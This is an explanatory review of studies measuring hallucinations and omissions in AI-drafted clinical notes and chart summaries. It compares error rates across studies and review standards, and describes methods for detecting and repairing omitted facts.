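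### One sentence in 68

Asgari and colleagues measured unsupported statements per sentence in 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, changing the prompt or the sequence of steps between experiments. They used GPT-4, and nearly all the transcripts came from PriMock, a collection of mock British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors. Two doctors from a group of 50 compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers marked as a hallucination any sentence the transcript did not support. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

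Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) were unsupported, and 84 of those (44%) were major errors. The doctors classed 82 of the 191 as fabrications, 56 as negations of something clinically relevant, 33 as mixtures of unrelated topics and 20 as invented causes. Major errors were most common in the plan, where colleagues look for instructions.

A clinician signs whole notes, so the chance of an error per note is more useful. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being unsupported, and errors are independent of one another, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is

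$$1-(1-0.0147)^{30}\approx 0.36$$

or about 36%. The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, so the example is close to the real length. For major errors alone, at 0.65% of sentences, the same calculation gives about 18%. Errors probably are not independent, because one confusing consultation can cause several in the same note. In that case fewer notes would contain an error, and those notes would contain more of them.

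The 1.47% is also an average over very different designs. In one experiment, GPT-4 listed the separate facts in the transcript before writing each note, and the 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, 25 of them major. This design accounted for more than a quarter of the hallucinations in the whole study. An experiment with a structured prompt and no such list produced nine hallucinations, four of them major, and the last in a series of prompts that made GPT-4 fill in fixed fields produced three. Breaking a conversation into facts may remove the context that shows how they relate, which is a risk for any system that condenses its evidence before drafting.

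Asgari and colleagues reused the same 25 consultation transcripts for each comparison, so the later prompts may partly fit them and the best results may be too optimistic. The 450 notes also appear to include 25 that clinicians wrote, since one of the 18 experiments tested human notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which had used the earliest of these prompts in its own product. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

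### Nearly one note in three

Fox and colleagues tested three scribes on sale in 2026. They ran 142 consultations through each one: 57 from PriMock, 45 from a set of simulated American visits, and 40 that they wrote themselves. Thirty of those 40 contained details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received the transcript and wrote two notes per consultation, each with a different template.

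Claude Opus 5 first read every note twelve times, looking for one kind of error in each of eleven passes and for any other errors in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed each of these separately, using the full note and transcript, and were told to reject it if the note could reasonably be defended. When the two disagreed, a third model decided. This left 618 findings, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, with a 95% interval of 27.0 to 35.6) contained at least one.

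That headline figure includes omissions, which appeared in 15.4% of the notes. Between 16% and 31% of the notes therefore had some other kind of error, mostly unsupported statements, depending on how many of them also had omissions. The 618 findings also include repeats, because several passes could find the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors by one method and 352 to 529 by another.

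The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medicines. Many were omissions, but some were substitutions. Scribe C replaced ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. It also replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine. The second-largest group, with 93 findings, was invented names and sexes. For example, a patient who introduced himself as John Smith was described as "a 32-year-old woman".

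At least one error remained in 43.4% of the notes on PriMock consultations, 28.3% of those on the American visits and 13.5% of those on the ten scenarios that the researchers wrote without planted difficulties. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of material. The rate also differed by product, at 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C, but this is not a fair ranking because Scribe A had the easier task of working from a transcript.

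Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had confirmed. One, a physician among the researchers, upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings, and the other, who had no part in the study, upheld 12 of 12. This is weaker support than it seems, because the clinicians also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors, so between them they turned down only one of 46 items. Either nearly everything the first model proposed and rated important was a real error, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible mistake. The researchers, who build commercial tools for evaluating AI, acknowledge that the samples cannot show which explanation is right.

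### What the record prevents and what it adds

None of the three scribes had access to a patient record, although many hospitals connect theirs to one. To estimate the difference this makes, Fox and colleagues excluded the two classes of error that a connected scribe would be most likely to prevent. Excluding invented names and sexes lowered the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 27.3%, and also excluding invented calendar dates lowered it to 24.8%. The scribes had produced those dates by turning remarks such as "yesterday" into a specific day, which a scribe that knows the date of the visit can do correctly.

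The 24.8% figure is not the error rate of a scribe connected to the patient's record. It doesn't account for errors the record might have prevented, such as the nifedipine error, which a medication list might have caught, or for errors the record would introduce. The guessing that produced the invented names could also continue wherever the record has a gap.

Outdated statements are the main drawback of giving a model access to earlier records. A scribe without the record can write "on warfarin" only if someone says it in the room, but a model with the record may receive the old line from several notes. Kruse and colleagues found outdated or disproven diagnoses in discharge summaries written with and without retrieval. The choice of earlier material also matters, since MedNotes drafts were more accurate with the most recent prior encounters than with the most similar ones.

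Access to the patient's record also changes the kind of mistake a model makes. In the ChatEHR summaries at Stanford, claims that contradicted the record were about twice as common as claims with no basis in it. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reported rates of 20% for factual mistakes and 2% for made-up content in MedAgentBrief, which drafts hospital summaries overnight from clinical notes.

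*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports the opposite pattern to MedAgentBrief, with hallucinations more common than inaccuracies. Of GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, 42% contained hallucinations and 10% contained inaccuracies. Both were most common in the plan. The average potential for harm was low, at 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. The difference from MedAgentBrief may be partly due to the older model and partly to how each study distinguished inaccuracies from hallucinations.

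The record can also contain false claims. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study of false medical claims placed in clinical notes and social media posts, in which language models sometimes passed the claims on. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, told HIT Consultant (2026) that the models can "treat confident medical language as true by default". If a model repeats a false claim from a discharge summary, the claim counts as supported by the usual definition, and a reviewer who compares the draft with the summary will find that they match.

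### Claims in Epic's chart summaries

The largest evaluation of a tool that works from the patient record is of Insights, Epic's chart summarizer. Bodanki and colleagues studied it in August 2026 across the seven hospitals of the Mount Sinai system in New York, collecting 706 summaries from 445 encounters. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results.

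To check that many summaries, they built an AI agent that splits each summary into atomic claims and flags those it classifies as hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries containing 2,012 claims, then tested it on five others containing 295 claims, where it agreed with physicians on 286 (96.95%). In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims, an average of about seven per summary.

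The detector was validated on only five summaries, which is few for so large a count, and one unusual patient could shift the result. If about one claim in eight is unsupported, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with physicians on about 88% of claims, so 97% agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If all nine disagreements were false alarms and the same pattern held throughout, the true rate of unsupported claims would be nearer 9%. If all were errors the detector missed, it would be nearer 15%. A rate of roughly one claim in ten is a reasonable reading, but the validation doesn't support a more precise figure.

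Yesil Science describes the flagged claims as fabricated, but the measurement does not establish that, because a detector can also flag a wrong date or a changed dose. The rate of flagged claims also depends on what the detector searched. If it searched only the notes Insights had used, it would flag a true claim whose source was elsewhere in the record.

Insights used an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes. This low share is less concerning because half of the text in the Penn Medicine records was duplicated and many old notes are irrelevant to today's visit. But using so few notes makes outdated statements more likely. If the summary draws on the March note that lists warfarin but misses the note that stopped it, the summary will still list the drug.

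Bodanki and colleagues also had Insights regenerate summaries and compared 385 pairs. The wording was identical in 32.7% of the pairs, and the meaning was the same in 37.9%. Two different summaries can both be accurate, because each may select different facts, but a clinician who has checked one cannot assume that the next contains the same claims. Of the clinicians they surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification.

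### Why the published rates disagree

The reported rates range from 1.47% to 42%, but much of that spread comes from counting different units. Asgari and colleagues counted sentences, Bodanki and colleagues counted atomic claims, and Kornblith counted whole summaries. Converted to notes, the 1.47% from Asgari and colleagues becomes roughly 36%, which is close to Kornblith's 42%. Fox and colleagues cite one study that found 23.6 errors per case and another that found errors in 26.3% of the elements of a note. Neither number can be compared directly with a percentage of notes.

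The other large factor is how strictly the reviewer judges. Fox and colleagues measured this by reviewing 1,295 of their candidate errors again, from 115 notes, about a fifth of the total. They changed only the instruction and kept the model, notes, transcripts and settings the same. The strict version told the model to reject a candidate if there was any defence for the note or if it was uncertain. The lenient version asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

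| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors confirmed | Notes with at least one confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of confirmed errors from 9.3% to 79.0%. The lenient review kept every error that the strict panel had confirmed and added 889 more, so the two standards differed over which errors were worth counting, not over what was wrong. Changing the model while keeping the strict instruction roughly doubled the share of notes with an error. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to the stricter model made almost no difference.

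No outside standard shows which figure is right. The two clinicians accepted all 13 rejected candidates, which suggests that human readers are closer to the lenient end, but 13 is a small sample and clinicians also disagree with each other. Fox and colleagues cite *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?* (2026), in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

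The panel's strictness also affects which errors appear common. The panel confirmed 32.2% of the candidates that involved a wrong dose or measurement and 24.6% of the fabrications, because a reviewer can check these against the transcript. It confirmed only 4.5% of the plans or possibilities written as done or definite. Reviewers could disagree about whether "we'll probably start a statin" justifies "start statin", and the panel had to reject anything arguable. The audit therefore probably understates this kind of error, lost hedging, more than any other class in the table of causes.

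Reasonable inferences cause a similar problem. If a patient takes metformin and monitors blood sugar, a model may write "type 2 diabetes" although nobody said it. Reviewers will disagree about whether this is an unsupported statement or competent note-writing. Vachhani and colleagues (2026), cited by Fox and colleagues, flagged 35.2% of a set of SOAP notes when they counted such inferences as errors and 9.1% when they did not. They work for a documentation vendor, and vendors benefit from the lower figure, but it is still difficult to decide which inferences count as errors. The problem may be more frequent in drafts based on earlier records, because the model has far more facts to infer from.

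A difference between two products' published rates could therefore come from different review instructions. The safest comparison tests both products on the same consultations with the same review. Even then, the ranking can change with the review standard. Under the lenient instruction, the share of candidates confirmed varied 1.2-fold across the three scribes instead of 4.5-fold, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks.

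### Errors in clinicians' own notes

Clinicians' notes also contain unsupported statements, so the error rate of drafts needs to be compared with that of human-written notes. Asgari and colleagues cite Moramarco and colleagues (2022), who found that human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each, while notes by BART, an early language model, averaged 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions.

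Palm and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of hallucinations, asking reviewers to judge an ambient scribe's notes and physicians' notes on the same encounters. According to Fox and colleagues, the study found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'. The study's researchers had ties to the vendor and measured hallucinations with a single yes-or-no question. The reviewers may also have applied a strict standard, since they found hallucinations in a fifth of the physicians' notes.

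Asgari and colleagues got a different result when clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the GPT-4 notes, and fewer omissions. Asgari and colleagues also claim that their best prompts produced fewer errors than humans do, but the comparison is loose. They compare one or two major hallucinations in 25 notes with Moramarco's figure of one error per note, which came from different annotators and was not limited to major errors.

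Findings on summaries written from records are also mixed. Clinicians rating summaries of the simulated primary care records that produced the metformin example found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and apparently 12 in those by other clinicians. They labelled only one of the AI's 11 a hallucination. At NYU Langone Health, Small and colleagues compared hospital course summaries for 100 admissions. The AI drafts needed less editing, but attending physicians flagged more inaccuracies in them than in physicians' versions, according to Becker's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

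None of these studies gives an error rate for human notes that would apply at another hospital. The comparisons range from BART's notes having nearly four times as many errors as clinicians' notes to GPT-4's having slightly fewer hallucinations. Copied text also makes the human baseline harder to establish. Grattan and colleagues found an error in copied text in 86% of intensive-care notes, far above Palm's 20%, partly because their figure includes omissions.

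Comparing a note with a transcript can also be unfair to the clinician who wrote it. A doctor may see a swollen ankle and record it without mentioning it aloud, or may know about a previous operation from years of treating the patient. Neither fact is in the transcript, so a reviewer would mark both as unsupported, although both are true. If software given only the recording included the same statements in its draft, they would be guesses.

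## Information left out of the draft

A clinician who checks every sentence of a draft against the record can still miss a fact that the draft leaves out. Omissions are probably more common than false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to their audit of three scribes, cites three other audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Asgari and colleagues also reported a higher rate of omissions (3.45%) than of hallucinations (1.47%).

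### Where a fact drops out

In the earlier example of the woman with swollen ankles, the cardiologist's June note recorded a fall at home. The new draft could omit the fall for several reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

| Where the fact is lost | What happens to the fall | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | She mentions it, but the cardiologist does not write it down | Asking her again |
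| Not retrieved | A search for "ankle swelling" returns other passages | A better search, or the whole record |
| Cut by a length limit | The June note does not fit in the prompt | A larger context window, or less repeated text |
| Retrieved but not written | The model receives the June note and writes only about apixaban | Comparing the draft with the evidence |
| Written too vaguely | The draft mentions "some mobility problems" | Comparing details as well as topics |

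A fact that nobody recorded is not strictly an omission, because the model never had it, but the next reader still has to do without it. There can be many such facts. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared therapists' notes on 45 rehabilitation sessions with transcripts of the recordings. Five language models voted on whether the transcript supported each of the notes' 862 claims, and the majority found no support for 475 of them (55%). Therapists watch how a patient walks and measure the distance, often without saying any of it aloud. Last week's note could supply only last week's walking distance.

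Vague wording is hard to count because every summary leaves out detail. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of its scale in *OmitEHR*, where they had GPT-5-mini compare 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with clinicians' hospital course summaries of the same stays. The summaries directly stated the content of 5.9% of the sentences. For another 30.5%, the summary made a related claim but left out a value, a time or a method. In one example, a note describes three days of worsening breathlessness in a patient with bronchiectasis, a chronic lung disease, while the summary only lists a flare of the disease as a possible cause. Leaving out the three days may be good editing, though a summary should usually keep details such as the dose of a blood thinner.

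### Epic's summaries at UC San Diego

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) tested an Epic chart summarizer that ran on the original March 2023 version of GPT-4. Ten physicians, six from emergency medicine and four from primary care, tried it on recent patient records in August and September 2024, before UC San Diego Health put it into use. The physicians selected notes listed in a patient's record, read the summary and could leave comments.

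The physicians commented on 147 summaries, and two reviewers sorted the comments by subject. Praise was the most common, with 71 comments. Missing information came up 46 times, and hallucinations or other false statements came up five times. One of those five comments was about a summary that gave the wrong severity for a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.

Another 27 comments were about technical limits, mainly the cap on length. The tool could process 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words of ordinary English, including the summary it wrote. The average Penn Medicine record is nearly three times that long. One physician wrote, "Token limit restricted summary to only 2 notes which was very limiting." Repeated text in the notes made this worse by using up space that another note could have filled.

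The model also left out facts it had received. One summary omitted a patient's evaluation for a kidney transplant, which was in one of the selected notes. Another omitted premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe premenstrual condition, although doctors had changed the patient's medication because of it. The physician who noticed this wondered whether the model was biased against women's symptoms, but a single case cannot establish that.

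These numbers count comments, so they are not error rates. Kahl and colleagues analysed what the physicians noticed and did not check each summary line by line against its sources, so some hallucinations probably went unreported. The physicians may also have spotted missing facts more easily than a doctor in a busy clinic would, because they had picked the notes themselves and their task was to give feedback. The rating that Epic required was less informative than the comments, since the physicians rated 133 of 208 summaries as positive but criticised some of those in their comments.

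The length cap is now out of date, but Kahl and colleagues suspect a second cause, which may last longer. The tool used the same prompt for every department, although an emergency physician and a family doctor look for different facts in the same chart.

### Complete emergency notes, incomplete summaries

In Kornblith's study of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, GPT-4 wrote a discharge summary for each visit from the full emergency note, which was typically about 800 words. Of these summaries, 47% left out information that the reviewing doctors considered relevant, and only 33% had no errors of any kind. Neither retrieval nor a length limit can explain the omissions, because GPT-4 received the whole note and the researchers had excluded notes of 3,500 tokens or more.

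| Type of error | GPT-4 summaries affected | GPT-3.5 summaries affected | Most common place in GPT-4 summaries | Average potential harm in GPT-4 summaries (0 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 47% | 50% | Physical examination (20% of summaries), history of the complaint (10%) | 0.67 |
| Hallucination | 42% | 64% | Plan, other events during the visit | 0.42 |
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 36% | Plan | 0.70 |

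GPT-4 most often left out abnormal examination findings, such as a cut or a heart murmur. It also left out scan results, symptoms and consultations with specialists. An emergency physician scored each error for potential harm, and two of the three errors that scored 4 or more were omissions. One was the activation of the hospital's emergency stroke response, and the other was a measurement of pressure inside the eye.

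The study probably overstates hallucinations relative to omissions, because its notes had gaps where software had removed identifying details. A hospital's own records would not have these gaps. Of the 48 hallucinations that the researchers categorized, 15 were GPT-4's guesses at the missing words. In the most dangerous error in the study, scored at 6, GPT-4 filled a gap by attributing a patient's vertigo to a stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

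Newer models have replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so current products may well omit less. Clinicians also leave things out, so the models should be compared with them. Fox and colleagues automatically audited 98 clinicians' notes on simulated consultations and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. In the 53 British notes, missing facts accounted for 574 of 1,030 discrepancies of all grades. That standard is strict, since a concise note can rightly leave out much of a conversation. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, the AI's summary got the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. Raters liked those 25 partly for their completeness, and in one case they found a significant omission in the clinician's version.

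### Nothing on the page to question

A reviewer who reads in a draft that a patient takes warfarin can check the record for it, but nothing in the draft prompts the reviewer to look for a fall that was left out. The reviewer has to remember the fall or find it again in the record, which, as Hossain and colleagues point out, brings back some of the work the software was supposed to save. The problem is probably worse when the missing fact comes from an earlier encounter, because the clinician may never have read that note.

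The evidence on how well human reviewers catch omissions is unclear. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarizes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 messages, four of which contained an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. Between 13 and 15 doctors did not adequately address these errors, and 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts were sent unedited. Fox and colleagues report that the doctors caught omissions about as often as inaccuracies, a quarter to a third of each. The doctors had no source document to check, but in another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who did have the source found 50.4% of the omissions.

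Language models show a much larger difference. Hospitals and vendors often use a second model as a judge to check the note against the transcript and report problems. To test such judges, Fox and colleagues listed the facts in each transcript and corrected a note until it contained them. They then made a copy with one change. In 293 of the 495 test pairs, the copy lacked a fact, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered one.

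They gave the pairs to eight versions of a judge built on one GPT model. The versions differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The eight versions ranked the flawed note below the one without the flaw in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, and in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50% on average.

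In practice, a judge sees one note and has no complete version to compare it with. Fox and colleagues told yes-or-no judges to look for missing information, and the judges flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission but also 32% of the complete ones. Neither rewording the prompt nor automatically searching for a better one produced a usable detector. A Gemini model did better, flagging 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of complete notes, but like the other judges it was far better at finding added or altered facts.

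### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues had more success when they replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with many smaller ones. In their pipeline, a model lists about 39 clinically important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades the remaining facts by importance. The judge then checks whether the note contains each fact. If any fact graded critical is absent, the software flags the note and names that fact.

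Averaging the answers is much less effective at detecting omissions. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. In a smaller test set, the rule about critical facts caught 2.7 times as many omissions as a cutoff on the average, with the same number of false alarms.

Another method uses less computation by putting the same procedure into one prompt, which tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one before scoring the note out of 10. An optimization program wrote this prompt, and it worked well only once the researchers let the judge reason at length. Any score below 10 flags the note.

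| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best yes-or-no judge | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

Both methods still missed most omissions. They did better on critical ones, of which the pipeline caught 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. They did worst when a fact was missing from its proper section but appeared elsewhere in the note. Of the 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. A colleague who reads only the history section of such a note will not see the fact.

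The test may favour the pipeline, because the researchers built the test notes from lists of facts, a method similar to the pipeline's. As a partial check, a physician on the team reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed. The physician did not know which judgement was which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

Results on real notes were less reassuring. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from their audit, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of these and 44.2% of the notes in which the audit confirmed no error. The pipeline flagged 51.7% and 22.4% of the same two groups. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the audit's strict panel rejected. With a new cutoff chosen using the real notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 5.2%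 of the others. A hospital would also have to choose its own cutoff using real notes.

### Adding what is missing

In a method published in September 2026, Coverage-Directed Revision, Hossain and colleagues use a list of this kind to repair the draft. The method works on the finished draft of any scribe, so a hospital could add it without changing the scribe.

First, a language model turns the transcript into a knowledge graph of clinical concepts, each linked to the places in the conversation where someone mentions it. A model then lists the concepts in the draft. The program treats a concept from the graph as missing if its name does not appear in the draft and its embedding has a cosine similarity below 0.80 with the embedding of every concept on the draft's list. Finally, the model receives a checklist of the missing concepts, each with up to two quotations from the conversation, and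 must add a short sentence for every concept its quotations support.

Suppose the woman with swollen ankles mentions her fall during the visit and the draft leaves it out. The checklist would contain "fall" and her own words about it, and the model would add a sentence to the subjective section. But the name test only looks for matching text, so if the draft mentioned "a fall in blood pressure", the program would mark her fall as covered.

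The researchers tested the method on the 45 rehabilitation sessions and measured recall, the share of claims in the therapist's note that also appeared in the draft. The method raised recall from 43.4% to 46.6% for GPT-5 Pro, and by 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points across models. Recall started low partly because therapists' notes include observations that were not spoken aloud, so the researchers also scored three open models separately on claims that the transcript supported and claims that it did not.

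| Model | Supported by the transcript: before | After | Not supported by the transcript: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.0% | 51.9% | 8.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50.4% | 60.1% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.1% | 68.7% | 17.3% | 18.1% |

The gain is concentrated in claims that a transcript can supply, as expected if the checklist works. On ACI-Bench, a public set of simulated consultations whose notes follow the conversation closely, recall started much higher, at 77% or more, and rose by 2.0 to 5.8 points. Some of the improvement comes from having the model review the draft again. When the researchers gave it the full transcript instead of the checklist, recall of clinical concepts was about 5% lower in relative terms.

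On the rehabilitation sessions, the three open models added 4,703 claims, or about 35 per note, but recovered only about one claim per note that the therapist had also written. A language model judged that the transcript supported 75% of the additions. It may have overlooked support in a long transcript for some of the others, almost nine per note, but the rest are probably new unsupported statements. Averaged over four models, precision (the share of the draft's claims that the therapist's note supported) fell from 26.3% to 22.0%, and F1 fell from 26.8 to 25.4. Hossain and colleagues reasonably argue that the therapist's short note makes a fuller draft look worse than it is, but a draft with 35 extra claims also takes longer to read.

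### Learning what clinicians include

A checklist of everything in a half-hour conversation is long, and a hospital stay produces hundreds of sentences of notes, so a system for detecting omissions has to identify which sentences matter. OmitEHR, which Stanford researchers published in November 2026, learns this from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use.

Lin and colleagues collected the notes and clinician-written hospital course summaries from 5,000 internal medicine admissions. GPT-5-mini marked which sentences in the notes had contributed to each summary. A smaller model then learned to predict this from the sentence's wording, its position, how often it recurred and the rest of the stay. For each new draft, the smaller model ranks every sentence in the notes and keeps the top 100. A language model checks whether the draft covers each of these, and the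 program shows the clinician any that the draft leaves out.

The researchers tested OmitEHR on summaries that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for 25 admissions, and compared it with a system in which a language model rated the importance of every sentence. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each summary without knowing which system they came from. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.32 from the comparison system. Both clinicians confirmed 2.84 and 0.68, respectively. In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both considered clinically meaningful, so a capable model from 2025 still left relevant facts out of nearly every draft.

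The check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary. The cost does not grow with the length of the stay because the language model always reads 100 sentences.

The study measures how many of the omissions OmitEHR flagged were real, but not how many it missed. OmitEHR checks only the top 100 sentences, which contained on average 52% of the sentences that had contributed to the clinician's summary. The share of facts it overlooks is probably smaller than the remaining 48%, because notes repeat information. OmitEHR also treats a sentence as covered when the draft makes a related but vaguer claim, so it would not flag the missing fall if the draft mentioned "some mobility problems".

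Because the model learns from clinicians' summaries, it would rank falls low if the doctors at that hospital seldom mentioned them. Lin and colleagues also used only notes from the current stay. A detector for drafts based on earlier records would need to learn which facts from earlier encounters still matter, and old summaries may be a poor guide to that if their writers had not read the earlier notes.

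### Completeness and length

A draft that repeated the whole record would omit nothing, but it would be too long to read. In the UC San Diego test, physicians complained 17 times about irrelevant information and six times that a summary was too long. One objected that a summary for a colonoscopy listed the patient's bunions and chicken pox.

A longer draft can still omit relevant information. In Kornblith's study, GPT-3.5's summaries were 57% longer than GPT-4's (a median of 370 words against 235), yet slightly more of them omitted something relevant. Completeness depends on which facts the model selects, and people and models often disagree about which facts matter. In a study by Fox and colleagues, two language models graded the importance of the same details without a written guide, and their agreement was 0.18, barely better than chance. Two models working from a written guide reached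 0.66. In the OmitEHR review, at least one clinician confirmed 141 candidate omissions as meaningful, but both confirmed only 71.

Stricter checks for completeness also produce more false alarms. When Fox and colleagues set their pipeline to flag missing facts of moderate importance as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of the notes with an omission but flagged 35.7% of the complete notes, since good notes routinely leave such facts out.

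Showing possible omissions beside the draft, as OmitEHR does, can limit the added length because the clinician decides what goes in. Reviewing them also takes time, and judging by the 25 test summaries, a clinician who reviewed ten candidates would reject four to seven.

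## Errors that return through the record

When a clinician signs a draft, it becomes part of the record, and a model may later use it as evidence for a new note. Suppose a draft for a woman with swollen ankles says "heart failure cannot be excluded", although nobody had raised heart failure, and her doctor signs it in a hurry. At her next visit, for a cough, the drafting tool retrieves the sentence and lists possible heart failure among her problems. A reviewer who checks the new draft against the record will find a signed note that supports it.

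Model-written text gives the next model more to read, and it can alter facts that later drafts repeat. DENSE reuses its own output by design, starting each note from a summary of the last note it generated.

### Adding model-written summaries to the record

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, November 2026) tested the two effects separately on 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, one per patient, all for circulatory, respiratory or infectious disease. MIMIC-III predates clinical language models, so the only model-written text was what the researchers added. Seven open models from the Gemma, Llama, Nemotron and Qwen families each read all the notes from a stay in order and wrote the hospital course summary, which the researchers compared with the clinician's own.

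For the first experiment, another copy of Qwen wrote summaries of about 200 words, each covering the notes up to a given point, and the researchers inserted them at random places in the record. They varied the inserted share of the final record, d, in seven steps from 5% to 50%. A record of W words needs dW/(1 − d) inserted words, so a 6,000-word record gets 316 words at 5% and 6,000 at 50%.

Any added text might lower quality by making the record longer, so the researchers also inserted other kinds of text of matching length in the same places. They used copied problem lists and similar sections, random excerpts from earlier notes, and template language with no facts about the patient. As a further control, they had Qwen paraphrase the copied problem lists.

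Copied and templated text made little difference, even when it filled half of the record. The model-written summaries lowered quality slightly, and the drop grew with their share of the record. The table shows the changes for the main test model, Gemma-4-26B, when inserted text made up half of the record.

| Measure | Model-written summaries compared with copied text | Rephrased copies compared with copied text | Model-written summaries compared with rephrased copies |
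|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (0 to 100) | −0.93 | 0.00 | −0.92 |
| Length, as a percentage of the clinician's summary | +17.2 points | +2.3 points | +15.0 points |
| Claims per summary | +5.4 | −0.2 | +5.7 |
| Share of claims that the clinician's summary supports | −3.5 points | −0.8 points | −2.7 points |
| Accuracy as rated by a model (1 to 5) | −0.37 | −0.01 | −0.35 |

The differences in the first and last columns are all statistically significant, and none in the middle column is. Rewriting by a model therefore did no measurable harm when the content stayed the same, which suggests that the harm came from the content of the model-written summaries, not their wording. When a quarter of the record was model-written, ROUGE-L scores fell by 0.66 to 1.13 points for each of the seven models. This effect was small, about half the variation between two runs of the same model on the same record.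 Qwen did no better or worse than Gemma with summaries Qwen had written.

The experiment shows most clearly that model-written summaries made the next summary longer and less like a clinician's. The lower scores do not necessarily mean that the summaries contained more false statements, because the evaluator compared each claim with the clinician's summary and not with the record. A true detail that the clinician had left out therefore counted as unsupported. The share of claims that contradicted the clinician rose by only 0.6 points. The prompt for the inserted notes also included an instruction to give more supporting detail, and the next model may have treated repeated details as important.

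*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reports that clinicians giving feedback on one scribe often complained of repetition and wordiness in the assessment and plan. The experiment gave every model the whole record, so it did not test whether model-written summaries would push the original notes out of search results.

### Adding a diagnosis that nobody made

The second experiment concerned what Liu and colleagues call diagnostic overcall, in which a draft lists a possible diagnosis that the record does not support. In their example, a patient keeps asking whether a cancer has come back, and the doctor, for that reason alone, writes that it is unlikely. A model might then record recurrence as a possibility under consideration.

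To imitate this, the researchers chose a diagnosis that was absent from the patient's codes and notes. In one set of tests, the diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main diagnosis, and in the other, one that rarely does. Qwen first rephrased a passage from a note without changing its meaning to make the control record. It then added the diagnosis to the rephrased passage as something possible or not excluded, and changed nothing else.

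The propagation rate is the share of patients for whom the diagnosis appears in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of the control record:

$$\text{propagation rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,(1-c_i)$$

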